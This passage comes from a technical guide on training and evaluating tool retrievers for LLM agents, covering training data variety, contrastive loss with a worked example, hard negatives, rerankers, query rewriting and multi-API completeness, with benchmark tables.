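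4. The software ranks the remaining requests by several measures of variety in vocabulary, grammar and meaning, and keeps the best overall.
5. The language model can also see the scores and the rejected requests, revise its own instructions and try again.

The measures in step 4 use different scales, so the software combines ranks instead of raw scores. A request's total is the sum of 1 / (60 + rank) over all the measures, which favours requests that rank well on most of them.

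The researchers compared the variety of argument values by taking 20 values of each type and grouping those with similar meanings. They then computed the entropy of the groups:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of the values in group *i*. The entropy is 0 if all 20 values fall into one group and log₂ 20 = 4.32 if each value has its own group. The new dataset averaged 4.32, the highest possible score, while ToolACE averaged 3.40. APIGen, another dataset of function calls, averaged 3.84 in a separate comparison. The method optimises entropy, but the new dataset also scored higher on a measure that the method does not optimise, which is based on how well the values can be compressed.

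To test whether variety helps, the team trained Llama-3.1-8B on their 1,793 examples and on samples of the same size from the other two datasets. On the part of BFCL they used, the model scored 85.2% with the new data, 77.8% with ToolACE and 77.1% with APIGen. It scored 38.3% without any of this training. On requests that no available function could answer, where the model should make no call, it did slightly worse with the new data, scoring 92.9% against 95.4% with ToolACE and 97.5% with APIGen.

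The lead of more than seven points is statistically significant, but variety may not account for all of it. The new examples also included unneeded functions that the team chose for their similarity to the request, which gives the model practice in rejecting functions that only look relevant. Wording and argument values also changed together, so the comparison can't separate their effects. This matters to an operator because argument masking during training is another way to deal with overused values, but it doesn't vary the requests.

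## Training the retriever

Operators can use a retriever without training it themselves. BM25 needs only the text of the specifications, and general-purpose embedding models are already trained on ordinary search data. A retriever trained on pairs of requests and specifications usually outperforms both, and the improvement is larger when those pairs closely resemble the requests and APIs the agent will handle.

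### How well untrained retrievers do

ToolRet gives the broadest test of untrained retrievers. To build it, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval Models Aren't Tool-Savvy*, merged more than 30 datasets into 7,615 requests and one catalogue of 43,215 tools, most of them web APIs. These are average scores, in percent, when the retriever receives only the request:

| Retriever | NDCG@10 | Completeness@10 |
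|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a very small embedding model | 16.3 | 16.2 |
| BM25 | 22.3 | 22.2 |
| bge-large, a mid-sized embedding model | 23.0 | 22.9 |
| NV-Embed-v1, with 7 billion parameters | 33.8 | 32.1 |

NV-Embed-v1 did best of the embedding models but found every needed tool for fewer than a third of the requests. Several models that do well in ordinary document search scored below BM25.

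Much of the difficulty comes from merging the catalogues. When the retrievers searched only the dataset each request came from, NV-Embed-v1 scored 59.7 and BM25 scored 50.1. Merging also brought together equivalent tools from different datasets, but only one of them is labelled correct.

Shi and colleagues also tested the retrievers with an instruction added to each request, such as "find tools that turn audio into text." This raised BM25's score to 36.5 and NV-Embed-v1's to 42.7. But GPT-4o was given the correct tools when it wrote the instructions, so an agent that has only the user's request would probably gain less.

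### What training on tool data adds

Shi and colleagues then trained four embedding models on 205,826 examples from ToolBench, ToolACE and APIGen. Training on requests alone raised NDCG@10 on ToolRet by 3.7 to 7.5 points, while adding instructions to the training requests increased the gains to 6.8 to 9.9 points and brought bge-large to 33.0. The smaller gains are the safer estimate because untrained bge-large already scores 38.5 when given the instructions at test time.

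The team also measured whether better retrieval led to more completed tasks. GPT-3.5 attempted ToolBench tasks with tools that bge-large had retrieved from the full ToolRet catalogue, and again with the labelled tools:

| Requests | NDCG@10, before and after training | Tasks completed, before training | After training | With the labelled tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tool | 34.3 → 71.1 | 50.6% | 59.5% | 62.0% |
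| Several tools from one category | 9.5 → 18.1 | 49.0% | 58.4% | 57.2% |
| Several tools from one collection | 29.7 → 67.9 | 56.9% | 59.2% | 67.4% |

Four retrievers, three groups of requests and two calling models gave 24 such comparisons, and training helped in all of them, by 2 to 10 points.

The ranking scores poorly predict the size of that benefit. In the last group, NDCG more than doubled, but GPT-3.5's task completion rate rose by only 2.3 percentage points. In the middle group, NDCG stayed very low, yet the agent did slightly better with the retrieved tools than with the labelled ones. The retriever probably found unlabelled tools that also worked.

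### The contrastive loss, with an example

Kong and colleagues' retriever has two encoders, one for requests and one for specifications. Each starts as Sentence-BERT, a small language model designed to produce sentence embeddings. The retriever ranks specifications by the cosine similarity between their embeddings and the request's.

Training adjusts the encoders so that each request lies closer to its own specification than to others. The software takes a batch of *K* pairs and uses the other pairs' specifications as wrong answers for each request. Kong and colleagues minimise this contrastive loss:

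*L* = −(1/*K*) Σᵢ log [ e^sim(*s*ᵢ, *s*ᵢ⁺) / ( e^sim(*s*ᵢ, *s*ᵢ⁺) + Σ_{j≠i} e^sim(*s*ᵢ, *s*ⱼ⁻) ) ]

Here *s*ᵢ is the embedding of request *i*, *s*ᵢ⁺ is the embedding of its correct specification, and the *s*ⱼ⁻ are the embeddings of the other specifications in the batch. The fraction in square brackets works like the probability of choosing the correct specification, and the loss falls as the fraction rises.

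Suppose a batch has three film requests with these similarities, where bold marks the correct specification:

| Request | Keywords endpoint | Credits endpoint | Discover endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What are the film's keywords?" | **0.6** | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| "Who directed the film?" | 0.5 | **0.4** | 0.3 |
| "Find films released in 1994" | 0.3 | 0.2 | **0.7** |

The retriever ranks the second request wrongly, since the keywords endpoint scores higher than the credits endpoint. The loss for each request is:

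- keywords: −log(1.822 / 4.963) = 1.002
- director: −log(1.492 / 4.490) = 1.102
- films from 1994: −log(2.014 / 4.585) = 0.823

The average loss is 0.976. If training raises the similarity between the director request and the credits endpoint from 0.4 to 0.7 and changes nothing else, the loss for that request becomes −log(2.014 / 5.012) = 0.912, and the average also falls to 0.912.

The ranking is now correct, but the loss has hardly changed, because cosine similarities can only range from −1 to 1. Many retrievers therefore divide each similarity by a small number called the temperature before computing the loss. *RATED* (Chen and Liao, 2026), which presents a retriever for agents whose tools sometimes fail, uses a temperature of 0.05. With that temperature, the same change lowers the loss for the director request from 2.14 to 0.02 and the average loss from 0.76 to 0.05. This version of the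 loss is usually called InfoNCE.

Kong and colleagues tested their retriever on 100 questions about a commercial security system with 45 APIs. Its recall@5 was 84.6% and its recall@10 was 98.5%. On a sample of ToolBench, recall was only 76.9%, and the calling model's accuracy fell from 76.7% with the correct APIs to 53.3% with the retrieved ones. The team suggests this happened because the retriever missed some APIs and the training data didn't cover the variety of the test requests.

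### Encoder size and batch size

A larger encoder helps less than one might expect. On ToolRet, the small, base and large versions of the E5 embedding model scored 20.0, 19.0 and 20.8. Models with 7 billion parameters scored clearly higher, at 26.1 to 33.8, but their training also differed from that of the smaller models. When Zhu and colleagues tested the newer Qwen3-Embedding family on Tool-DE, the 8-billion-parameter version scored only 1.4 to 4.2 points higher than the 0.6-billion version, depending on the type of tool. Training the smaller version on tool data raised its score by more than that, as measured on the original labels.

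Embedding length also matters little. Xu and colleagues tried lengths from 300 to 2,048 and got the best NDCG@5, 87.1, with 768. The other lengths scored between 84.7 and 86.0.

A larger batch gives the retriever more wrong answers to learn from for each request, but it also takes more memory. Xu and colleagues used 64 pairs per batch, and Chen and Liao used 8 on a graphics card with 12 gigabytes of memory. Losses from different batch sizes aren't comparable. With *K* pairs per batch, a retriever that scores every answer equally has a loss of log *K*, which is 1.10 for three pairs and 4.16 for 64.

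Large batches cause another problem when the catalogue is small. The TMDB training data has 33,169 pairs but at most 54 different specifications, so a batch of 64 must repeat at least one. Unless the software removes the duplicates, the loss counts a second copy of the correct specification as a wrong answer.

The same thing can happen with a request that needs two APIs. If both pairs for the film keywords request fall into one batch, the loss pushes the request away from the search endpoint in one pair and towards it in the other. The software should leave such entries out of the sum, or put the pairs in different batches.

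### Hard negatives

Most specifications in a random batch are easy to reject. A request for film keywords has little in common with a currency converter, so the retriever learns almost nothing from comparing them. A hard negative is a wrong specification that closely resembles the right one. For the film request, it could be TMDB's endpoint for the keywords of a television series.

In the worked example, adding that endpoint with a similarity of 0.58 would raise the loss for the keywords request from 0.14 to 0.60, at a temperature of 0.05. The higher loss would push the retriever more strongly to separate films from television series.

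The usual way to find hard negatives is to run a retriever and take wrong tools from near the top of its results. Xu and colleagues picked one wrong tool at random from the first ten. Leaving hard negatives out of training lowered NDCG@5 from 87.1 to 84.0 on ToolBench requests that combine tools from one category.

*When Tool-Backed Skill Retrieval Fails* (2026) compares four kinds of negatives for training the embedding model BGE-M3. Wrong tools with similar embeddings worked best, with a coverage score of 88.5%, followed closely by wrong tools that BM25 ranked highly, at 87.8%. Random tools did less well, and tools from the same category as the correct one did worst. Sharing a category evidently doesn't make two tools easy to confuse, and negatives chosen this way may also include more tools that could do the job.

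Hard negatives become easier as the retriever improves, so some methods replace them during training. In *MagicSelector* (2026), each version of the model ranks the tools, and the wrong tools it ranks highest become the negatives for training the next version. *PORTS* (2026) updates the tool embeddings and the hard negatives at regular intervals.

### When a negative is actually correct

The search for hard negatives also finds APIs that do the same job as the labelled one. Training on these as negatives teaches the retriever to rank suitable APIs lower for the request. Zhu and colleagues found that about two thirds of steps had at least one alternative tool, which suggests that this happens often.

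Shi and colleagues defend the original labels by arguing that similar tools often differ in useful ways. For a request to search for news in Chinese, a search tool with a language setting is a better match than one without. A retriever should learn such differences, but training it to prefer one of two interchangeable APIs does not help.

*RzenEmbed* (2025), a paper on image and text retrieval, leaves a negative out of the loss if its similarity to the correct answer exceeds a fixed threshold. For APIs, this could remove the most useful hard negatives. The film and television keywords endpoints, for example, have almost the same description but are not interchangeable. It is safer to have a language model check whether a candidate could replace the labelled API, at least for the negatives most similar to that API.

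### Putting a reranker on top

A reranker is a second model that reorders the retriever's best results. The common type, a cross-encoder, processes the request and one specification together, so it can relate details in one text to details in the other. This processing can't start until the request arrives, so reranking 50 candidates takes 50 comparisons per request. The reranker also can't recover an API that the retriever left out of the 50.

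Rerankers that haven't been trained for tools give mixed results. On ToolRet, Shi and colleagues applied several to the results of NV-Embed-v1, which had an NDCG@10 of 33.8 on its own. The best, bge-reranker-v2-gemma, raised it to 35.5, but MonoT5 lowered it to 28.9 and mxbai-rerank-large to 24.8.

Chen and Liao found that the same reranker can improve retrieval on one set of requests and worsen it on another. They collected 5,172 tools from four agent platforms and built two test sets. One uses requests written by a small language model, and the other matches ToolBench requests to the collected tools. The reranker raised recall@5 from 65.4% to 84.0% on the ToolBench requests but lowered it from 82.3% to 73.5% on the model-written requests. An operator should therefore test a reranker on the agent's own requests, and could train it on the same pairs and hard negatives as the retriever.

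### Training on the agent's own APIs

For GOAT, Min and colleagues trained all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the model with the lowest score in the ToolRet table above. For the four areas of GOATBench, they used 12,966 pairs that their call-first pipeline had generated. They measured recall@5, and also recall when the retriever returns exactly as many specifications as the request needs:

| Retriever | Recall@5 | Recall with no spare places |
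|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.0% | 19.5% |
| After training | 81.5% | 63.1% |

The gain is far larger than any on ToolRet, probably because the same pipeline produced both the training pairs and the drafts of the test tasks. Users who word their requests differently from the pipeline may see a smaller improvement. But an operator who knows which APIs the agent will use can generate training pairs for those APIs, which can make even a very small encoder useful.

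With a recall of 81.5%, the retriever still produces many shortlists that lack an API the request needs. If it missed each API independently, only 54% of requests that need three APIs would have all three on the shortlist.

The retriever released with ToolBench in 2023 was an early example of the same approach. It is a fine-tuned version of BERT-base, a small language model from 2018. Xu and colleagues report these NDCG@5 scores on ToolBench:

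| Retriever | One tool | Several from one category | Several from one collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 19.7 | 11.0 | 20.4 |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 | 58.8 | 30.7 | 46.8 |
| ToolBench's own retriever | 89.7 | 77.9 | 87.1 |

Trained retrievers scored far higher than general ones in these tests, but the gap is weak evidence of how they would compare with a current embedding model on real users' requests. The training and test requests came from the same generator, and the OpenAI model dates from 2022.

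### Feedback from a language model

Labelled pairs tell the retriever which API was correct, but not whether its shortlist would be useful to the model that has to make the calls. Xu and colleagues use a language model's feedback to close this gap:

1. The retriever returns ten tools.
2. GPT-3.5 summarises what the user wants and what each tool does.
3. It judges which of the user's goals the tools cover and whether the best tools are at the top.
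4. If something is missing or badly ranked, it rewrites the request with more detail, and the retriever searches again.

The researchers collect the rewritten requests beforehand, label each with its round number, and train the retriever on them. The same cycle then runs for up to three rounds when the agent is in use.

On requests that combine tools from one category, NDCG@5 rose from 77.9 for the ToolBench retriever to 87.1. The share of tasks an agent completed rose from 68.5% to 75.6%. The calling model in that test was ToolLLaMA, so the feedback from GPT-3.5 was useful for a different model too.

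The main drawback is that extra rounds take time. Three rounds took 10.3 seconds per request, compared with 6.1 for one. The advantage also almost disappeared on two benchmarks with other tools, where NDCG@5 rose by only 0.3 and 1.3 points.

A retriever benefits more from rewritten text if it has trained on the same kind of text. Sengupta and colleagues make this point about searches that use a language model's description of an imaginary tool. They include the model's reasoning and the tool's name and description in the training input.

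*PORTS* trains the retriever to rank tools by how much their documentation helps a language model predict the correct call. During training, the model receives one tool's documentation at a time, and its confidence in the correct call determines how high the retriever should rank that tool. The language model doesn't change, and the retriever can search without it afterwards. However, the correct call names one particular tool, so an equivalent tool may not get full credit.

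### Learning from failed calls

An API can match a request perfectly and still be out of service. Chen and Liao report that more than half of the tools in the catalogues they collected had serious faults, such as broken links or missing authentication. Their system, RATED, keeps the trained encoders fixed and learns from the results of calls:

1. The encoders select the ten tools most similar to the request.
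2. A small linear model for each tool estimates how likely it is to work for this request, with a bonus for tools that the system knows little about.
3. The software combines the similarity *S*, this estimate *B* and a score *M* for the quality of the tool's documentation and source: 0.75*S* + 0.15*B* + 0.10*M*.
4. The agent calls the highest-scoring tool, and the software updates that tool's linear model with the result. Older results gradually lose weight.

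The researchers tested this in a simulation. They ranked the correct tools by how often the requests needed them, skipped the top 10% and made a number equal to 30% of all the correct tools fail permanently. These are the results for the next 3,000 requests:

| Method | Chose a failed tool | Chose the correct tool, and it worked |
|---|---|---|
| ToolBench's retriever | 86.2% | 10.5% |
| RATED without feedback | 19.4% | 78.7% |
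| Try up to three tools per request | 19.1% | 82.9% |
| Never use a tool again after one failure | 1.9% | 80.2% |
| RATED | 2.9% | 82.1% |

The drop from 19.4% to 2.9% measures what feedback adds. The comparison with 86.2% mostly reflects how badly ToolBench's retriever did on this catalogue.

Simple rules came close to RATED. Trying up to three tools gave slightly more successes, but it means waiting for failed calls. Excluding a tool after one failure avoided faulty tools even better, but in practice it would ban a tool after a brief outage. The simulated failures never ended, so the test doesn't show whether RATED would start using a tool again once it was repaired. RATED adds only 0.17 milliseconds per request, so it is easy to try alongside a retry rule.

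### Adding APIs and deciding when to retrain

Adding a new API takes only a new entry in the index, but a retriever trained on the old APIs may rank it badly. A new tool has no call history, so RATED also gives it a starting score based on its documentation and source. Chen and Liao have not yet tested this on newly added tools.

ToolBench's retriever has a mixed record. Xu and colleagues tested it on two benchmarks with other tools, and it scored higher than OpenAI's embedding model on NDCG@5 in both, by 74.2 to 72.0 and by 53.0 to 39.9. Those catalogues were small, with 50 and 498 tools.

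ToolBench's retriever did much worse on Chen and Liao's 5,172 tools. The requests came from ToolBench, so their style was familiar and only the tools were new. Recall@5 was 40.9%, compared with 75.0% for the OpenAI model. The labels may favour general embedding models, because the candidates came from one of them. But *STUN-Bench* (2026), which tests retrievers on tools held out of training, also reports that ToolBench's retriever fails to match requests to descriptions it was not trained on.

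GOAT's training partly carried over to new APIs. On GOATBench tasks that combine APIs from different tools, training both the retriever and the calling model raised selection accuracy from 15.5% to 42.5% for unseen tasks, a little over half the gain it produced for seen tasks. The test doesn't show how much of the gain came from the retriever.

More varied training data can help a retriever handle a wider range of requests. In *When Tool-Backed Skill Retrieval Fails*, a retriever trained on a broader collection did better across 4,996 requests from many sources than one trained on a narrow set of requests, though the latter did best on requests similar to those it was trained on.

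An operator can test in advance how urgently new APIs will require retraining. *STUN-Bench* suggests setting some tools aside, removing every training pair that involves them, and checking that no training request is nearly identical to a test request. The operator then compares the trained retriever with its untrained version on the tools set aside. If training still helps, the operator can add new APIs to the index without retraining first. If the untrained version does better, each batch of new APIs needs its own training pairs soon after it arrives.

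Retraining is also worthwhile when recall on new APIs falls well below recall on old ones, or when users start to word their requests differently. The new training set should include pairs for the old APIs, so the retriever doesn't get worse at finding them. After retraining the specification encoder, the operator has to embed the whole catalogue again, because vectors from the old and new encoders are not comparable.

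## Handling vague requests and tasks that need several APIs

A single similarity search compares the user's request with one specification at a time, so even after good training it can miss APIs the request needs, for two reasons. First, people usually state a goal rather than the function that would achieve it. Someone who asks "What is The Shawshank Redemption about?" needs TMDB's keywords endpoint but doesn't mention keywords. Second, some APIs are needed only for an intermediate step, such as the film search that supplies the film's ID, and may not resemble the request at all.

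Rewriting the request can close much of the first gap. To close the second, the retriever needs to know which APIs work together.

### How much vague wording hurts

*Tool Retrieval Bridge* measures the first gap with the VGToolBench benchmark. GPT-4o received each ToolBench request and the APIs it needed, then rewrote the request in everyday language without the technical details. For example, a request for statistics on skilled players of Dota 2 and World of Tanks became a request about top players in "popular games".

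Each cell below contains three scores, for the original requests, the vague ones, and the vague ones after a small language model has rewritten them. Each score is the average of NDCG@5 and NDCG@10.

| Retriever | One tool | Several from one category | Several from one collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 23.6 → 13.0 → 24.3 | 18.7 → 9.3 → 19.6 | 26.2 → 14.8 → 20.3 |
| text-embedding-ada-002 | 57.1 → 47.6 → 54.4 | 37.6 → 29.5 → 34.2 | 49.1 → 43.1 → 47.9 |
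| ToolBench's own retriever | 85.5 → 67.8 → 77.5 | 77.8 → 54.0 → 65.2 | 66.5 → 52.4 → 62.1 |

When requests were worded vaguely, BM25's scores fell by 44–50% because it depends on shared words. The OpenAI embedding model's scores fell by 12–22%. ToolBench's retriever dropped by 21–31% but still scored well above the others.

By contrast, Hathidara and colleagues found that BM25 did slightly better on their short requests than on the originals. They rejected only requests that named a correct tool, whereas the other study instructed GPT-4o to replace technical terms, which removes many of the words that BM25 could match. The two studies also use different measures.

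### Rewriting the request

Kachuee, Ahuja and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Tool Retrieval by Leveraging Large Language Models for Query Generation*, give the example of a user who has watched television all day, is bored at home and wants ideas. An embedding search may well return APIs for TV shows. Their method puts a language model in front of the retriever:

1. The model reads the request and describes up to five APIs that could help, each in fewer than 20 words.
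2. The retriever searches with each description and with the original request.
3. The software takes one result from each list in turn, skipping duplicates.

The team tried a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model with a prompt alone and with two kinds of training. In the first kind, the model learned to reproduce the descriptions of the correct APIs. In the second, it wrote several sets of queries for each request, the retriever tried them all, and the model trained on the sets that worked best. These are the recall@5 scores on a filtered part of ToolBench:

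| What the retriever searches with | APIs seen in training | New APIs |
|---|---|---|
| The request alone | 63.8% | 75.3% |
| Queries from the prompted model | 57.9% | 71.8% |
| Queries after training on API descriptions | 87.3% | 76.2% |
| Queries after training on the best queries | 85.3% | 78.5% |

Prompting alone made retrieval worse. In early trials the model tended to answer the user instead of describing APIs, though a current model would probably follow the prompt better. Training the model improved retrieval a great deal for familiar APIs but by only about three points at best for new ones. The retriever was a general embedding model without tool training, so training the retriever instead might produce some of the same gain.

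*Re-Invoke* needs no training. Besides inventing requests for each tool document, it uses a language model to extract the intents from a user's message and leave out the background. For example, a user planning a summer in France wants to improve their French. Searching with the whole message finds a travel assistant, but searching with the intent "improve French language skills" should find a language-learning tool. If a message contains several intents, *Re-Invoke* ranks the tools separately for each one and takes the best from every list.

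On ToolBench requests that combine tools from one category, the full method raised NDCG@5 from 38.8 to 53.8. Extracting intents alone raised it to 51.6, and the invented requests alone raised it to 41.4. The invented requests helped more on the single-tool requests of ToolE, a benchmark whose documents contain only a name and a description. They raised the score from 65.2 to 78.1, while extracting intents raised it only to 67.6. It therefore makes sense for an operator to start with invented requests if its specifications are thin, and with intent extraction if its users ask for several things at once.

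It is riskier to have a model imagine the right tool's documentation and then search for something similar. In the *Re-Invoke* tests, this lowered the score on the same-category requests from 38.8 to 22.2, probably because the imagined documents differed too much from the real ones. Sengupta and colleagues got better results with queries that also contain the model's reasoning. Scores rose by 8% for a Qwen3 embedding model and 19% for BM25, but they conclude that imagined tools are not enough by themselves.

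*Tool Retrieval Bridge* rewrites vague requests with a Llama model that has 3 billion parameters. The model first learns to turn each vague request back into the original. Then it writes four versions of each vague request, the retriever scores them, and the model is trained to prefer the highest-scoring version to the lowest-scoring one. This second stage accounted for about half of BM25's gain on same-category requests but only about a fifth of the gain for ToolBench's retriever.

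BM25 did slightly better on the rewritten requests than on the originals in two of the three groups. The two embedding retrievers recovered between 47% and 79% of what they had lost. Rewriting raised the time per request with ToolBench's retriever from 0.11 to 0.84 seconds.

These recovery rates are probably too optimistic for real users. The model was trained on GPT-4o's rewrites and then tested on undoing more of them. It also has to guess which games a user means when the request doesn't say. On requests that people had curated for the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, the gain was smaller. Retrieval rose from 48.3% to 52.8%, and the share of entirely correct calls rose from 49.1% to 54.8%. Neither *Re-Invoke* nor the method of Kachuee and colleagues has results on VGToolBench, so their gains can't be compared directly with these.

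### Requests that need no API

The bored user may not need an API at all, since a language model can suggest a walk or a board game without one, but a retriever returns its closest matches anyway. *MassTool* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds a first step that estimates the probability that a request needs a tool, and retrieval runs only if this step predicts that a tool is needed.

Ordinary tool datasets contain no requests that can be answered without tools, so the team collected 31,229 requests from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. They kept those that were moderately similar to tool requests, with a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, because very different ones would be too easy to reject. A language model and human annotators then checked that each could be answered without tools.

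The detector also helps with retrieval. Its internal representation of the request acts as a set of gates that strengthen or weaken parts of the request's embedding before the search. Removing this connection made retrieval considerably worse.

The main tests measure only retrieval, so they don't show how often the detector wrongly withholds tools. Because that mistake is more serious than an unnecessary search, an operator should send requests to the retriever when it's unclear whether they need a tool.

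### When every API has to be present

Suppose a request needs three APIs and the retriever finds each of them 90% of the time. If these events are independent, the chance that all three are in the shortlist is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, or 73%

With six APIs, the chance of a complete shortlist falls to 53%. To get a complete shortlist 90% of the time for three APIs, the retriever would have to find each one 96.5% of the time.

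The misses may not be independent, so the true share of requests with a complete shortlist could be higher or lower than the estimate, anywhere from 70% to 90%. A badly worded request can keep all three APIs off the shortlist at once. If every miss fell on the same requests, the shortlist would be complete 90% of the time. But the shortlist has limited places, so an API that moves up can push another out. If no request ever lost more than one API, the misses would affect 10% + 10% + 10% = 30% of requests and leave 70% complete.

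Misses seem to cluster in the same requests. Zhang (2026), in *Completeness and Cost of Retrieval Structures for Multi-Tool Requests in LLM Agents*, tested several retrievers on 7,961 ToolRet requests, limiting each search to the tools in the request's own dataset. For requests that need three tools, the embedding model bge-base found 46.8% of the needed tools in its top ten results (recall@10). If it found each tool independently, all three would appear in the top ten for 0.468³, or about 10%, of these requests. The actual figure was 16.9%.

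Completeness still fell steeply as the number of tools rose:

| Tools needed | bge-base | COLT, first stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.2% | 64.2% |
| 2 | 42.6% | 52.5% |
| 3 | 16.9% | 23.4% |
| 4 or more | 12.9% | 12.9% |

COLT's first stage is an embedding model trained on ToolBench. It did worse than bge-base on requests that need one tool but better on those that need two or three. More than half of ToolRet's requests need only one tool, so a developer who chooses a retriever by its overall score can easily pick the wrong one for an agent with multi-step tasks.

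### Learning which APIs belong together

Qu, Dai and colleagues introduced COLT in 2024 to retrieve complete sets of tools. *Towards AI Search Paradigm* (2025) describes COLT's two training stages. The first is the usual contrastive training on requests and tools. The second uses graphs that connect requests, tools and "scenes" (the full set of tools for one request). A tool's embedding then reflects the tools it works with as well as its own description. If many training requests use the film search together with the keywords endpoint, a new request for keywords can bring up both.

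Lin and colleagues compared COLT with ToolBench's training method on the same base model, Contriever. COLT raised recall@5 from 70.8% to 85.0% on requests that combine tools from one category and from 80.1% to 85.5% on those using tools from one collection. Their own system, which also uses graphs and looks up similar past requests, reached 89.6% and 89.0%. When Zhang reran COLT's code on the same-category requests, recall@5 was 85.3% but completeness@5 was only 70.9%.

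It is less certain that the graph stage is responsible for COLT's performance, because Sengupta and colleagues report much better results for the simple first stage than for the second.

### Splitting the request

Splitting a request into sub-queries works well when the user states several goals. For example, "What are the film's keywords, and who directed it?" becomes two searches, so the credits endpoint no longer has to outrank keyword endpoints to be retrieved.

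The sub-queries still come from the user's words, which don't mention the film search. Zhang had a language model split requests for AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps such as email, shopping and payments. Recall@16 rose from 19.0% to 41.7%, but completeness rose only from 2.0% to 3.5%. About half of the missing APIs supply an input to an API already in the shortlist. Planning first, as Zhang, Surana and colleagues do, may work better because the plan can include steps that get those inputs.

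### Following outputs to inputs

A retriever can add missing APIs to its shortlist by using a graph that links API outputs to the parameters they can fill, like the one GOAT builds to generate training data. For example, if the retriever has found the keywords endpoint, the graph links its `movie_id` parameter to the film search endpoint, so the retriever can add that endpoint too.

For *In-N-Out* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2025), two experienced software developers labelled links between one API's output and another's input by hand, covering 550 APIs. Automatic filters first cut about 2.2 million output-input pairs to about 52,000, and the developers found nearly 35,000 links among these. About half the links always work, and the others work only sometimes, as when a note happens to contain the email address the next call needs.

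The team then gave the software an API with a missing input and asked which other API could supply it. The baseline ranked all APIs by similarity to the description of the missing parameter. The other versions moved linked APIs to the top of that ranking. These are the shares of cases with the right API in first place:

| Source of the links | NESTful, 93 APIs | AppWorld, 457 APIs |
|---|---|---|
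| No links | 43.3% | 51.8% |
| Predicted by a trained model | 79.9% | 64.6% |
| Labelled by people | 84.3% | 75.4% |

Qwen2.5-32B, which predicted the links, had trained only on the labels for the other set of APIs, so an operator might get useful links without labelling any. But training does matter, since GPT-4.1 without it classified only 70.0% of test pairs correctly on NESTful and 47.7% on AppWorld, where guessing among the three classes would give 33%.

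This test starts from a known API and a known missing parameter, so it doesn't show how to find the first API. The effect on whole tasks was also modest. When Lee and colleagues added predicted links to the documentation of τ-Bench, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 50% to 60% on 50 airline tasks (five more tasks) and from 60.9% to 62.6% on 115 retail tasks (two more). In one airline task, the agent had entered the flight's departure date as the passenger's date of birth, but with the added links it looked up the real date of birth first.

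*Tool Graph Retriever* (2025) builds the links between tools into their embeddings in advance. A trained classifier predicts which tools depend on each other, and a graph network then mixes each tool's embedding with those of its neighbours. At request time, the system runs an ordinary similarity search. The method depends on the classifier's accuracy, and the number of pairs to check grows with the square of the catalogue's size. The 54 TMDB APIs form 2,862 ordered pairs, but ToolBench's 16,464 APIs form about 271 million, so a large catalogue needs rules that discard most pairs with little computation.

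### Retrieving again as the plan unfolds

Patel, Belli and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Tool Dependency Retrieval for Lightweight Function Calling*, update the shortlist of tools at every step of the plan, using both the request and the calls planned so far. In the more accurate version of their retriever, one small trained layer on top of a fixed embedding model estimates how likely each tool is to come next, and the calling model receives only the tools that score above a threshold.

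In one example, a user wants the agent to summarise a PDF, add the summary to a note and email the file to a professor. The plan already contains `open_file` and `summarize_pdf`. A retriever that uses only the request proposes those two again. One that uses only the last call spreads its predictions over seven tools, because people do many things after summarising a PDF. The new retriever returns the tools for adding to a note, finding an email address and writing an email.

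The new retriever's advantage grows with the length of the plan. On two-step plans in TinyAgent, a set of everyday computer tasks, the request-only retriever ranked a correct next tool first in 50.0% of cases, compared with 96.3% for the new retriever. On nine-step plans, the figures were 12.9% and 85.1%.

The paper reports success rates 23% to 104% higher than with the best static retrievers. These are relative gains from a low base, and the range matches the results for one small model, Qwen3 1.7B. Its success rate rose from 7.1% to 14.5% on TinyAgent and from 17.3% to 21.3% on a set of machine-learning tasks. A plan counts as a failure if even one function or parameter is wrong.

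In a separate test in the same paper, *Tool Graph Retriever* raised a very small model's share of correct function choices, compared with plain similarity search, from 15.8% to 21.5% on TinyAgent and from 7.9% to 14.6% on the machine-learning tasks. It made no difference on a set of multimedia tasks. The step-by-step retriever scored 65.1%, 27.8% and 27.0% on the three sets, respectively.

However, this retriever needs correct solutions to past tasks, and the more accurate version does badly with fewer than about 1,000 of them. It can't handle tools missing from those examples. The agent in these tests also planned every call before running any, so the retriever never had to react to an unexpected result. A model that runs its own searches through a provider's API can react to such results, and it needs no past solutions.

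### What a complete shortlist costs

Zhang compared most of these approaches on two sets of multi-step requests. AppWorld has 345 requests and 456 APIs, and the median request requires six APIs. MCP-Bench has 103 tasks and 257 tools from real MCP servers. The table gives completeness@16 and the median number of language model runs during retrieval.

| Method | Model runs | AppWorld | MCP-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
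| BM25 | 0 | 0% | 12.6% |
| Embedding search, bge-base | 0 | 2.0% | 27.2% |
| Embedding search, e5-base | 0 | 6.4% | 33.0% |
| Split request, then bge-base | 1 | 3.5% | 35.9% |
| Choose servers, then tools (MCP-Zero) | 1 | 0% | 24.3% |
| Dependency graph (Graph-of-Skills) | 0 | 9.6% | 24.3% |
| Level-by-level search (AnyTool) | 31 and 38 | 30.1% | 39.8% |
| COLT, trained on these catalogues | 0 | 32.8% | 58.3% |

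Several elaborate methods did no better than a simple search. On MCP-Bench, plain e5-base beat both the dependency graph and MCP-Zero, and came within three points of splitting the request. The graph had little information to draw on there, because none of the tools declares its output format. On AppWorld, a graph built by fixed rules did about as well as one built with a language model's help (11.9% against 9.6%). MCP-Zero's AppWorld score is partly due to the set-up, since it never returned more than 12 APIs.

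AnyTool and COLT performed equally well on AppWorld. AnyTool needed no training but took about five minutes and 100,000 tokens per request. COLT used no language model but was trained on 75 to 90 labelled requests for the same tools. The plain embedding models had no such training, so comparing them with COLT doesn't show how much of the benefit came from COLT's design and how much from the labelled requests. Training alone was evidently not enough, because a simplified version of HYSET, another set-based method, was trained on the same labelled requests and still completed almost no requests on AppWorld.

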